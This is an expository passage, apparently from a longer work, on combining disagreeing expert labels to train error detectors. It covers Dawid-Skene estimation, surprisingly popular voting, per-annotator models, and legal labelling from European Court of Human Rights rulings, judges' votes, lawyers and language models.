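*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) deals with patient records in which several observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. Its model treats the true answer as a hidden variable and estimates it together with each observer's error rates.

For an error detector, two rates describe each expert. Sensitivity is the probability that the expert says "error" when the statement is one, and specificity is the probability that the expert says "no error" when it is not. Suppose that 30% of statements are errors, that A and B each have a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.8, and that C has 0.9 and 0.95. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the drug statement is an error:

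If it is an error: 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.0108  
If it is not: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.0266  
Probability of error: 0.0108 / (0.0108 + 0.0266) = 0.29

The majority is therefore probably wrong. A general practitioner is three times as likely to say "error" about a real error as about a sound statement, so two such votes multiply the odds of an error by nine. C's "no error" divides the odds by 9.5, and sound statements were more common to begin with. A third general practitioner who independently said "error" would raise the probability to 0.55.

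Now suppose that B simply copied A. B's vote then adds no information and drops out of the calculation:

If it is an error: 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.018  
If it is not: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.133  
Probability of error: 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.133) = 0.12

Treating a copied vote as independent more than doubles the estimate. Votes can also be dependent without copying, as when A and B rely on the same outdated drug guide.

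For any number of experts and labels, the formula is

$$P(y = k \mid y_1, \ldots, y_M) \propto d(k) \prod_{m=1}^{M} A_m(y_m, k)$$

where $d(k)$ is the overall frequency of label $k$ and $A_m(y_m, k)$ is the probability that expert $m$ gives label $y_m$ when the right label is $k$.

In practice nobody knows the error rates, so the developer estimates them with a procedure called expectation maximisation:

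1. Start with a guess at each statement's probability of being an error, such as its share of "error" votes.
2. Use these probabilities to calculate each expert's sensitivity and specificity, and the overall frequency of errors. A statement with a probability of 0.29 counts as 0.29 of an error and 0.71 of a sound statement, so C's "no error" adds 0.29 to C's missed errors and 0.71 to C's correct passes.
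3. Use the new rates to recalculate every statement's probability.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The procedure can settle on a local optimum, so the starting guess matters, but it often works well. Ibrahim and colleagues compared methods on three crowd-labelled data sets with known correct answers. Majority vote was wrong on 34.9%, 21.3% and 10.3% of the items, compared with 30.0%, 12.0% and 7.3% for Dawid-Skene.

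### When the hidden label is the truth

The Dawid-Skene procedure uses only the votes to estimate which division of the items into two hidden classes best explains who agreed with whom. Calling one of those classes "errors" requires further assumptions.

A model is identifiable if enough data would determine its parameters. With two experts, the model is not identifiable without further assumptions, because the frequencies of their four possible vote patterns give only three independent numbers for five unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and the overall frequency of errors. Three experts produce eight patterns, which give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns. Ibrahim and colleagues explain that the three must also label enough of the same items, and that each expert's votes must carry some information about the hidden class.

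Even then, the classes can be swapped without changing the fit. In the swapped solution to the drug example, 70% of statements are errors, A and B each have a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.4, and C has a sensitivity of 0.05 and a specificity of 0.1. This solution gives every pattern of votes the same probability as the original does, but the probability that the drug statement is an error becomes 0.71 instead of 0.29. Developers rule it out by assuming that experts do better than chance. For a simpler model with one accuracy per person, *On the Impossibility of Convex Inference in Human Computation* (2014) lists three common forms of this assumption: every annotator is right at least half the time, the annotators are right at least half the time on average, or one particular annotator is right at least half the time.

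The more demanding assumption is that experts' mistakes are independent once the right answer is fixed. Even experts who have never met can violate it, because some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose that half of all errors are obvious, and an expert notices 90% of them, while the other half are subtle, and an expert notices 30%. Each expert notices 60% of errors overall, so under independence two experts would both miss 16% of errors. They actually both miss 25%, because they tend to miss the same ones. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* describes the same problem in medicine, where every test for a disease may work less well on mild cases.

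The basic model also uses the same error rates for every item. C's high specificity may come mostly from routine statements, but the model applies it to contested ones too, where C may be no better than A or B.

The worst case is when most of the panel shares a false belief. Suppose a court overruled a rule last month, and only one lawyer on a panel of five has noticed. The panel labels 1,000 statements, 100 of which are correct under the new rule but wrong under the old one. The four lawyers who missed the change label all 100 as errors, and the fifth labels them as correct. Of the remaining 900 statements, 200 are errors, and each lawyer independently labels 90% of the 900 correctly.

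A Dawid-Skene model fitted to these votes would find about 300 errors instead of 200. It would estimate that the four lawyers are right about 91% of the time and the fifth about 81%, when the true figures are the other way round. A developer who used these estimates to choose which lawyers to rehire would drop the fifth, the only one who knew the current law.

Torrance (1994) described this pattern in a thesis on evaluating medical tests. When some observers' mistakes are dependent, the model usually underestimates their error rates and overestimates those of any independent observers. It also tends to overestimate how common a disease is when fewer than half of the patients have it. The same problem affects panels of AI judges. *AGORA* (2026) warns that an aggregate learned from the judges alone inherits their shared biases. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Dawid-Skene did slightly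 worse than majority vote on one data set.

One remedy is to group experts whose votes are closely correlated and estimate a collective opinion for each group before combining those opinions. This would help if B copied A. Ibrahim and colleagues report that it improved accuracy in a simulation with 80 annotators in four groups. But a panel of five gives little evidence about which experts belong together, and if the whole profession holds the same false belief, there is no second group to compare it with.

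These problems don't justify treating one expert's judgements as the correct answers. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found in simulations that wrongly assuming independence biased the results, but was still much better than treating one imperfect test as perfect. Majority vote may be safer when the model fits badly. *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) describes voting as robust to wrong modelling assumptions and the Dawid-Skene estimator as sensitive to them.

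None of this helps if a contested item has no right answer. The model still returns a probability, but the hidden class may just be the view of the largest group of experts who tend to vote together.

### Surprisingly popular answers

Dawid-Skene needs many items to estimate how reliable each annotator is. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes a rule that works on a single question and can pick an answer that only a minority gave. Each person answers the question and predicts how other people will answer. The rule picks the answer whose share of the votes is higher than the average prediction.

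The main example is the question "Is Philadelphia the capital of Pennsylvania?" Most people say yes, because Philadelphia is a large and famous city in the state. Those who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they realise that most people will get it wrong. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes, and fewer people vote yes than predicted.

Prelec and colleagues illustrate this with a model. Two-thirds of people vote yes in the actual world, but 20 out of 21 would do so if Philadelphia really were the capital. People know both of these figures but not which world they live in. A yes voter is 2/3 confident that Philadelphia is the capital, and a no voter is 5/6 confident that it is not:

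Yes votes predicted by a yes voter: (2/3 × 20/21) + (1/3 × 2/3) = 86%  
Yes votes predicted by a no voter: (1/6 × 20/21) + (5/6 × 2/3) = 71%  
Average prediction: (2/3 × 86%) + (1/3 × 71%) = 81%  
Actual yes votes: 67%

"No" gets 33% of the vote but people predicted 19%, so it is the surprisingly popular answer. The general proof for two-answer questions uses the same idea. The right answer gets a larger share of the vote than it would if it were wrong. Each person's prediction is a weighted average of those two shares, so people underestimate the right answer's share.

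Asking people how confident they are is not a substitute for asking them to predict how others will vote. Prelec and colleagues construct a second question, about whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, with exactly the same votes and levels of confidence as the first, but this time the majority is right. No rule that uses only votes and confidence can answer both questions correctly. The predictions differ, though. On average, people expect only 42% to say yes about Columbia, and 67% do.

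They tested the rule on 490 items, including state capitals, trivia, the prices of artworks and photographs of skin lesions that dermatologists judged benign or malignant. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority vote overall, with 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on trivia.

The results for art show how voting can make a shared bias worse. The average art professional had about a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth more than $30,000, but the majority vote was right only about 10% of the time. Professionals know that expensive works are rare, so each leans towards a low price when in doubt, and a vote counts that same knowledge once per person. Reviewers who know that errors are rare may accept doubtful statements for the same reason.

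The theorem assumes an unlimited number of ideal reasoners who know how the votes would split under each possible answer, and whose private evidence is independent once the answer is fixed. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) notes that the guarantee holds even if the crowd is on average less accurate than a random choice. But the available evidence has to favour the right answer, and Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can fail when the evidence is incomplete or misleading.

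Real experts may also misjudge what their colleagues believe. If informed dissenters wrongly think that most people agree with them, as the judges in the pollution case did, their predictions make their own answer less surprising. A fringe view can also win if the majority underestimates how common it is. Suppose 10% of doctors believe a false claim about a vaccine and expect 30% of doctors to share their belief, while the other 90% expect only 3% to do so. The average prediction is 5.7%, which is below the actual 10%, so the false claim is surprisingly popular and wins. This can't happen among ideal reasoners, since they would know how common the fringe view is.

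Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for legal disputes, among other things. The theorem assumes an unlimited crowd, but on a panel of five lawyers, one changed vote moves the result by 20 percentage points. The theorem also assumes that one of the answers is right. If Hart was correct that the law left the question of Burr's chicken coop undecided, the rule would still select a verdict, but the theorem would give no reason to trust that verdict.

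### Predicting each expert separately

A developer can also avoid combining the votes before training. For the drug statement, the options compare as follows:

| Rule | Training target | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | The view of most experts |
| Unanimous items only | None | Nothing, because the item is dropped |
| Soft label | 0.67 | The share of experts who say "error" |
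| Dawid-Skene, independent votes | 0.29 | The probability of the hidden label "error" |
| Dawid-Skene, B copied A | 0.12 | The same probability, with one vote fewer |
| Separate predictions | 1 for A, 1 for B, 0 for C | What each expert would say |

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tested predicting each annotator's labels separately, using 27,665 social media posts labelled for hate speech by 18 annotators, with at least three per post. They compared a language model trained on majority labels with three alternatives. The first trained a separate model for each annotator. The second used a single model with one output per annotator. The third, called the multi-task model, shared most of its layers across annotators but fine-tuned a separate final layer for each. For the comparison, they checked the majority vote of the predicted labels against the majority vote of the real ones.

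The multi-task model had the highest F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, here out of 100) at 59.5, against 57.3 for the model trained on majority labels. The separate models scored 53.5, probably because some annotators had labelled few posts. A similar design for a probe would fit one set of weights per expert to the same activations, $p_j = \sigma(w_j \cdot h + b_j)$. It would share less between experts than the multi-task model does, so it would need many labels from each expert.

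The spread of predicted votes also indicates when a detector is likely to be wrong. On a scale from 0 to 0.25, the average spread was 0.049 when the multi-task model predicted the majority label correctly and 0.170 when it did not. A system could send items with a high spread to a human reviewer. A developer who only needs to know how much experts will disagree may not need to model each expert. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues trained a model to predict the amount of disagreement directly, and it did about as well as the multi-task model.

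On a second data set, of emotions in Reddit comments, the multi-task model beat the majority-label model on two of six emotions, or four of six after the researchers removed annotators with 1,000 labels or fewer. The two models' ranges of scores largely overlapped. Grouping annotators may be a better use of scarce labels. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) modelled clusters of annotators who tend to agree, and this worked better than majority labels or one model per annotator.

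Gordon and colleagues extend the idea with jury learning. Their system learns from 107,620 comments, each with five toxicity ratings from a pool of 17,280 people. It predicts how any of these people would rate a new comment, using the comment's text, the person's past ratings and characteristics such as age, gender and politics. The user specifies a jury, such as six women and six men. The system draws many juries that match this description, averages the predicted ratings within each one, and returns the median of those averages.

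Eighteen online community moderators composed juries in this way, and their choices changed 14% of the classifications. On a five-point scale, the system's predictions for individual jurors were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model trained on combined labels. Using the median protects against bad predictions for a few jurors, but less well against mistakes that affect most of them.

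Jury learning requires the developer to state whose judgement counts. A hospital could fill most of the jury seats with pharmacologists when a statement concerns drug interactions. But the verdict is still a prediction of opinion, and choosing pharmacologists brings it closer to the truth only if they know more about the question. The method also needs far more people than most expert panels include. If a panel has one pharmacologist, the system can't distinguish what pharmacologists in general think from what that one thinks.

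### Disagreement as information

Some researchers, often called perspectivists, argue that data sets should preserve disagreement instead of resolving it. Offenhuber (2025), in *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth*, quotes an early statement of the position by Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty: "disagreement is not noise but signal".

The simplest argument for this view is that combining votes discards information. A developer who keeps every vote can calculate a majority label, a soft label or a Dawid-Skene probability later, but nobody can recover the votes from a majority label. The votes may show that a statement is ambiguous, or that two groups of experts read it differently.

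Perspectivists also object to how statistical models treat a consistent minority. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, criticises what it calls the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which such models treat people as faulty instruments and real differences of outlook as error. This worry applies even to questions with a right answer, as shown by the model that rated the best-informed lawyer as the least reliable.

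Combining votes also means choosing whose judgement should count, and with majority vote, whoever recruits the panel makes that choice. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues cite interviews about gang-related tweets. People from the communities under discussion drew on their own experience and labelled the tweets differently from graduate students. On an ordinary crowdsourcing platform, there would be too few such people to avoid being outvoted. General practitioners on a medical panel would likewise outvote the few specialists in a rare disease.

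The obvious reply is that some splits are just mistakes. When a medical expert in Cecil and Freedman's study withdrew a verdict about ulcerative colitis after reading a comment, the first verdict was not a perspective worth preserving. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, accordingly treat disagreement as a difference in reliability. They train a language model and estimate each annotator's expertise at the same time, using

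$$P(\text{label } y \text{ from annotator } i) = \beta_i P_\theta(y) + \frac{1 - \beta_i}{K}$$

where $P_\theta(y)$ is the language model's own probability for the label, $K$ is the number of possible labels, and $\beta_i$ is the annotator's expertise, from 0 for random guessing to 1 for a perfect expert. Unlike voting, this works even when each item has only one label, because annotators are compared through the language model's predictions.

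In one of their data sets, on whether Wikipedia comments are personal attacks, annotators' agreement with the gold label ranged from 9% to 100%. A different outlook alone is unlikely to explain 9% agreement on a yes-or-no question, since guessing would do better. That annotator may have mixed up the two labels, in which case Dawid-Skene could learn to reverse the votes, but the formula above can at best ignore them. On three data sets with real annotators, Ghiasvand and colleagues' method beat the best of its competitors, which included majority vote and Dawid-Skene, by an average of 2.9 points. However, the researchers had selected the annotators who agreed most and least with the gold labels, so differences in reliability were unusually large.

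Another reply is that a detector still needs a criterion of success. Offenhuber reports a warning from Uma and colleagues that modelling many annotators may only move the problem from judging the data to judging the detector. Among the perspectivists, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues compared their models partly by how well they predicted the majority vote, and Gordon and colleagues measured how well theirs predicted people's ratings. These are reasonable tests for detectors of offensive language, where people's reactions are a large part of what matters, but they would not show whether two drugs are safe together. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues limit their claims to subjective tasks and acknowledge that, on more objective tasks, models trained on particular annotators may not carry over to new annotators.

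These replies are arguments against treating every vote as equally valid, but not against keeping the votes. Storing each verdict with an anonymous identifier for the expert takes little effort and doesn't commit the developer to a particular target. Soft labels are suitable when the target is the profession's opinion, but when it is a fact, a few answers from outside the panel are more useful than a better formula for combining votes. Ibrahim and colleagues note that even a small number of known labels can improve the estimated error rates. In the example of the overruled rule, checking a handful of the 100 disputed statements against the new judgment would show that the fifth lawyer was right.

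## Choosing labels in law: court decisions, judges' votes, lawyers and language models

Courts decide disputes and publish the results, so law has an unusually large supply of answers from outside any panel. Suppose an AI system states that a country denied someone a fair trial. A developer could label the statement using the court's ruling, the judges' votes, the opinions of lawyers who read the case, or another language model's answer. These labels will often agree, but they measure different things.

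### Outcomes that nobody observed

Court rulings are free and plentiful, but many disputes never reach the court whose view the developer wants to predict. *Label Indeterminacy in AI & Law* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2025) applies to law a problem that other researchers had described in medicine. If doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. If a judge refuses bail, nobody learns whether the defendant would have come back for trial. A detector trained to treat the refusal as the right answer learns to repeat past detentions instead of predicting who would return.

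Label indeterminacy is easy to confuse with selection bias. Suppose a developer has data on 1,000 disputes, 700 of which settled. Dropping the settled disputes causes selection bias, because people don't settle at random and the other 300 may be unusual. If the developer keeps them, their labels are indeterminate because no court ever ruled on them. Burr's case would have had the same gap if nobody had appealed.

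Legal indeterminacy is separate from whether a court label exists. A dispute that settles before judgment has no court label, even if the law was clear, and a court may have labeled a question to which the law gave no single answer.

### Nine ways to label a Chamber judgment

Steging and Zbiegień studied the European Court of Human Rights, where a Chamber of seven judges hears most cases. A few go on to the Grand Chamber, whose 17 judges have the final say and can reach the opposite conclusion. Steging and Zbiegień treated Grand Chamber rulings as the truth and Chamber rulings as uncertain, since the Grand Chamber might have disagreed with them.

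They trained a language model to read the facts of a case and predict whether the country had violated the right to a fair trial under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The training data came from 157 Grand Chamber cases and 5,031 Chamber cases decided before 2015. The two test sets contained later cases, 34 from the Grand Chamber and 871 from Chambers. Because 87% of the Chamber training cases were violations, the researchers built seven training sets with equal numbers of violations and non-violations, and averaged the results.

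They compared nine ways of handling the Chamber cases. The most complicated, inverse propensity weighting, leaves them out but gives extra weight to Grand Chamber cases that resemble them. If one kind of case had a one-in-ten chance of reaching the Grand Chamber, each case of that kind that got there would count ten times. The method requires every case to have some chance of getting there, which Steging and Zbiegień say is false in practice. It also requires the data to include everything that influences which cases reach the Grand Chamber.

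They scored the models with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{TP \times TN - FP \times FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ are the numbers of violations and non-violations that the model predicted correctly, $FP$ is the number of false alarms, and $FN$ is the number of missed violations. The coefficient is 1 for perfect predictions, about 0 for guessing and −1 if every prediction is wrong. It is useful when one outcome is much more common than the other. About 70% of the Chamber test cases were violations, so a model that always predicted a violation would be right about 70% of the time, but its coefficient would by convention be 0.

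The table gives average scores multiplied by 100, with the standard deviation across the seven training sets:

| Treatment of Chamber cases | Main assumption | Grand Chamber test | Chamber test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the Chamber's ruling | The Grand Chamber would have agreed | −5 ± 6 | 14 ± 3 |
| Leave them out | Cases reach the Grand Chamber at random | 19 ± 20 | 0 ± 3 |
| Leave them out and reweight the rest | The data explain which cases reach it | 23 ± 17 | 1 ± 7 |
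| Copy the label of the most similar Grand Chamber case | Similar texts mean similar rulings | 5 ± 11 | 9 ± 7 |
| Enter each judge's vote separately | All votes are equally valid | −6 ± 15 | 16 ± 4 |
| Use the share of votes for a violation | An average of votes is meaningful | 2 ± 17 | 14 ± 4 |
| "Violation" if any judge found one | That judge is right | 1 ± 19 | 12 ± 6 |
| "No violation" if any judge found none | That judge is right | 4 ± 17 | 14 ± 3 |
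| Keep only unanimous cases | Unanimous judges are right | 1 ± 13 | 15 ± 4 |

Keeping the Chamber's ruling as the label, which is the usual practice, did fairly well on Chamber cases but no better than guessing on Grand Chamber cases. Reweighted Grand Chamber training had the opposite result. A developer who tested only on Chamber cases would have rejected the method that scored highest against the chosen standard of truth.

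However, with 34 test cases, a few predictions make a large difference. Of those cases, 16 were violations and 18 were not. Scores close to 23 and −5 could arise like this:

10 violations and 11 non-violations right: (10 × 11 − 7 × 6) / √(17 × 16 × 18 × 17) = 0.24  
8 violations and 8 non-violations right: (8 × 8 − 10 × 8) / √(18 × 16 × 18 × 16) = −0.06

The first model gets 21 cases right and the second gets 16, a gap of about five cases. On a test of this size, a single model that guessed at random would score between about −34 and 34 95% of the time. Averaging seven models reduces that noise, but by less than seven separate tests would, because the models are all tested on the same 34 cases and share many of their training cases.

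Even if the gap is real, it may have a cause other than wrong Chamber labels. The statements of facts in Grand Chamber cases are more than twice as long on average, and over half of those in the training data were too long for the model, so the researchers had to cut them. A model trained on short, routine cases might do badly on Grand Chamber cases even if the Grand Chamber would have upheld every Chamber ruling. Comparing the two rulings in cases that both bodies decided would test the Chamber labels more directly.

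The choice of method can also change the prediction for an individual case. For one Chamber case, the average predicted probability of a violation was 0.93 when one judge's vote for a violation was enough to label a training case as a violation, and 0.02 when training used only unanimous cases. A second case showed an equally large gap between two methods. Steging and Zbiegień found no clear reason for either gap. They don't recommend any of the nine methods, and present the experiment to illustrate how much an untestable assumption can matter.

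### Whether finality makes a ruling true

A ruling is not true just because it is final. Most people would trust the Grand Chamber over a Chamber because nobody can overrule it, but a Chamber judgment also becomes final if the case goes no further. If finality made rulings true, a developer would have no reason to treat those Chamber judgments as uncertain. The only uncertainty is whether the Grand Chamber would have ruled the same way.

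A final ruling settles what the Court decided, so it can show whether the statement "the Grand Chamber found a violation" is correct. The statement "the trial was unfair" is harder to label. On Dworkin's view, the Grand Chamber could be wrong about it, while on Hart's, the ruling may have settled a question that the law had left open. Steging and Zbiegień also discuss the legal philosopher Dennis Patterson, for whom the truth of a legal claim depends on the accepted forms of legal argument. That view ties truth more closely to what legal institutions endorse, but a final ruling could still rest on an argument that other lawyers reject.

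A developer can avoid this dispute by adopting the prediction policy described for Burr's case, with the Grand Chamber as the named court. The developer would then mislead users by presenting the detector's flag as a finding that the statement is legally wrong.

### Judges' votes

The European Court of Human Rights also publishes how many judges voted each way on each article. Xu, T.Y.S.S and colleagues (2024), in *Through the Lens of Split Vote*, collected these votes for about 11,000 cases. The cases contained 17,604 claims that a country had violated a particular article, and the judges split on about 7% of them. In about 60% of the split Chamber votes, one judge dissented from the other six.

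These figures help explain why several of Steging and Zbiegień's methods had similar scores. When all seven judges agree, the developer gets the same label from the ruling, the separate votes, their average or any one judge's view. The Chamber was divided in both of the cases where the predictions differed greatly. Split votes are uncommon in Xu and colleagues' figures, although Steging and Zbiegień call these two cases ordinary.

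Judges deliberate before they vote, so a unanimous vote doesn't show that seven lawyers would have reached the same conclusion independently. Another seven judges might also have split differently, since the Court's judges come from 46 countries with different legal traditions.

Xu and colleagues looked for circumstances in which the judges' votes split more evenly. They measured this with entropy, which is zero for a unanimous vote and highest for an even split. Average entropy was slightly higher in cases against countries with a strong democratic reputation (0.51 against 0.48), and higher when the applicant belonged to a vulnerable group (0.62 against 0.50). Xu and colleagues conclude that disagreement is more closely associated with social and political context than with uncertainty about legal rules.

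The evidence for this conclusion is weak. The published test statistic for vulnerable applicants, 1.89, would normally give a p-value of about 0.06, not the reported 0.006. The measure of legal uncertainty was whether the Court had listed a case as a "key case", and judges disagreed slightly less in key cases than in others. Xu and colleagues explain that the Court chooses key cases after deciding them and may prefer ones on which the judges agreed.

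Judges' written reasons may not reveal why they voted as they did. *Judge AI* (2026) discusses an experiment in which sympathy for one side seems to have influenced judges deciding an appeal, though they avoided mentioning it.

#### Training a model on the votes

Xu and colleagues then trained a model to predict violations from the facts. Its F1 score, averaged over the articles, was 69.3 on unanimous votes and 53.7 on split ones. On average, giving the model the facts raised the probability it assigned to the actual outcome when the vote was unanimous, but slightly lowered it when the vote was split. Among the split votes, however, the model's difficulty with a case was almost unrelated to how evenly the judges had divided (correlation −0.07).

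Training on soft labels, which record a 6–1 vote as 0.86 instead of 1, helped only slightly on one measure and hurt on another. The average gap between the model's probability and the judges' share of votes fell from 26.2 to 25.8 percentage points, but the F1 score also fell, from 68.0 to 65.2. One likely reason is that soft and hard labels are identical for the 93% of votes that were unanimous. A single dissent changes the label only a little, and the training data contain few evenly divided votes to learn from.

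A second method, temperature scaling, produced a more impressive number, but it did so by moving every prediction toward 50%, whether or not the judges were split. It divides the log-odds behind each prediction by a constant, which Xu and colleagues set to 5.5, so a prediction of 98% becomes 67% and one of 2% becomes 33%. The model's confidence then matched its accuracy much better. Its average distance from the judges fell from 41 to 28 points on split votes, but it rose from 25 to 37 points on unanimous ones.

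Temperature scaling moves every prediction towards the middle. Suppose the judges vote 6–1 for a violation and the model gives a violation a 2% chance. Raising that to 33% brings it closer to the judges' 86%, but the prediction still favours the wrong outcome. The method doesn't help the model identify which cases divide judges. Xu and colleagues therefore advise looking at the whole distribution of predictions before trusting an average.

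Votes and rulings taken from an official database still need checking. Xu and colleagues found inconsistent information about violations in about 2% of their training data. They also note that the Court's registry usually drafts the case documents, which may affect how the facts appear. In the cases that Steging and Zbiegień used, the Court recorded the facts after it had ruled. The wording may therefore give a detector hints of the outcome that someone assessing a new dispute would not have.

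### Lawyers' labels

Lawyers can label statements that no court has considered, and a developer can ask them exactly the question the detector has to answer. But published data sets often omit their disagreements. Braun (2023), in *I beg to differ*, surveyed legal data sets for machine learning and found that all traces of disagreement had been removed from every one he analysed. The accompanying publications often gave little detail about how the original judgements were turned into a gold standard.

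In *Annotating Legal Cases from the European Court of Human Rights*, Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon took the opposite approach and released each annotator's labels under an anonymous identifier. Their two studies, both on Article 6, also show that agreement depends strongly on the question. In one, 27 final-year law students read the legal section of each judgment and marked which of 23 legal factors and issues the Court had found. They agreed 90% of the time, with a kappa of 0.57. In the other, 41 students read only the facts and predicted the outcome. They agreed around 70% of the time overall, with a kappa between 0.21 and 0.27, depending on the conditions.

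The second group received less training in the legal task and included computer science students, so the difference between the groups doesn't show that predicting outcomes is inherently more contested. The first group could also read the Court's reasoning, so their labels mostly measure whether students can recognise what a judgment says. A detector trained on those labels might be good at checking summaries of judgments but poor at assessing a legal claim that no court has decided.

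In the prediction study, more legal education didn't reliably lead to more agreement. Students who had specialised in the Convention agreed with each other less often than students with a general legal education, although under most conditions both groups agreed more than the computer scientists. Mumford and colleagues had no labels from experienced practitioners, so they can't say whether practitioners would have agreed more.

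Zanoli, Barbini and colleagues (2023), in *Annotators-in-the-loop*, asked nine licensed Italian lawyers to divide 50 court judgments into sections such as background, claims, reasoning and decision. These sections can overlap, because Italian judges often announce part of a decision in the middle of their reasoning. The whole group met three times to rewrite the instructions, instead of having a senior lawyer settle such problems. They agreed that a passage of reasoning could contain a decision, and marked it accordingly.

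The researchers recorded how certain the lawyers felt, how well they agreed with each other, and how often they revised their own work, but used no gold standard. The lawyers became more certain after negotiating the instructions, but certainty is weak evidence that the result is right. Zanoli and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, outside law, in which pairs of annotators wrote instructions together. Agreement improved within each pair but fell sharply between members of different pairs. A group can therefore resolve its internal disagreements and still produce labels that reflect its annotators' idiosyncrasies. Keeping the instructions from before and after each meeting would at least show which conventions the group had chosen.

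### The same legal question, twenty times

Language models are much cheaper than lawyers, but in 2023 they were worse at some legal labelling. *Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) tested how well models could find paragraphs containing legal reasoning. Models given only a written description of the task flagged too many paragraphs or too few, and did worse than models trained on expert labels. However, the expert labels had taken weeks of work and discussion.

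A model's label is hard to interpret if the model changes its answer when asked the same question again. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested this with 500 questions based on US federal appeals that judges had decided by two votes to one. The language model o1 summarised each case, changed the names and presented the best arguments for each side with equal strength. The researchers then asked three other models 20 times which side should win, at temperature 0, a setting meant to remove random variation.

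| Model | Questions with both answers | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The middle column counts a question as unstable if even one answer out of 20 differed from the rest. A model that gives its less common answer only 5% of the time will give both answers in 64% of such tests, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. The percentages therefore don't mean that the models were equally likely to give either answer on half of the questions. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, a disproportionate number of the unstable questions had only one or a few differing answers.

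A legal expert who reviewed pairs of opposite answers found no unsound legal analysis. The models had weighed the arguments differently, much as the judges had. But instability was a poor guide to which questions divide experts. Judges split on all 500 questions, yet Claude 3.5 gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 of them. All three models were unstable on only 24 questions, compared with the 11.5 expected if their instability were unrelated.

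Agreement between different models can be misleading too. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 agreed with each other 79% of the time, far more often than either agreed with the court. Similar training might explain this, or the summaries might have accidentally favoured one side. The models' low agreement with the courts counts less against them, because the judges had the full record and the summaries were written to make the two sides look equally strong.

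### The same clause in nine wordings

American judges often ask how ordinary speakers would understand a word in a contract or statute. In a dispute over whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what the word meant. If the labels are meant to capture ordinary usage, they should measure lay opinion, and legal expertise may even make them less accurate.

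Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, tested 15 models on 138 insurance disputes, with nine wordings of the question for each. They asked whether the policyholder was covered in one wording, reversed "yes or no" in another, and in others asked whether the model agreed or disagreed that the policyholder was not covered. The verdict should have been the same each time, but it was in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. With the simplest wording, three models gave the same verdict on all 138 disputes, which suggests that their verdicts did not depend on the facts.

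Some of the wordings were confusing, such as "Do you disagree that John is not covered?", which is hard for people too. Purushothama and colleagues had no human answers to all nine wordings for comparison. Four wordings produced two-thirds of the minority verdicts, but even without those four, the models were consistent on only a third of the items.

The researchers also had about 30 lay judgements per dispute from an earlier survey. GPT-4's answers came closest to these judgements. With the simplest wording and a cut-off chosen using the human answers, it matched the majority on 83% of disputes. Always answering "covered" would have matched it on 61%. In one dispute, a cracked bathtub leaked paint that an artist had poured into it. The policy covered water escaping from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage, but only 17% of the human answers did.

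*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) defends the use of language models in legal interpretation. It argues that critics should report how often rewording reverses a model's verdict, not just how much it shifts the model's probabilities, and that courts can measure a model's uncertainty before relying on it. Purushothama and colleagues did count reversals and found many. Measuring uncertainty is good advice for developers too, but it would help only if they also checked that confident labels were correct.

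Kruse (2026) reports a more favourable result. GPT-4o simulated 2,835 respondents to a survey about the word "vehicle", and its answers were not significantly different from theirs. This is encouraging for a developer who wants to know whether ordinary people would call Burr's chicken coop a vehicle. But one well-known survey is a narrow test, and the result doesn't show that the model would match people on unfamiliar words.

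### Newer models

More recent tests show less of this instability. Purushothama and colleagues cite a follow-up by Petersen and others, which found that GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, though its verdicts still didn't match people's well. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal questions in the language of calm or distressed members of the public. Of three leading models, at least one was almost unaffected, while others were more sensitive. The old rates for GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to a current model, and a developer has to test the model that will supply the labels.

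In Kishore's simulation, models were more consistent across repeated runs than across different combinations of model and wording. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) found that a model can become more consistent when a question is repeated and less consistent when it is reworded. Labels that stay the same under both repetition and rewording can still be wrong. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested four systems on 93 items from legal documents, under 12 conditions each. The systems gave the same answer every time on 72 to 84 of the items, but between 8% and 20% of those consistent answers were wrong, and a filter that kept only stable labels would have kept these errors.

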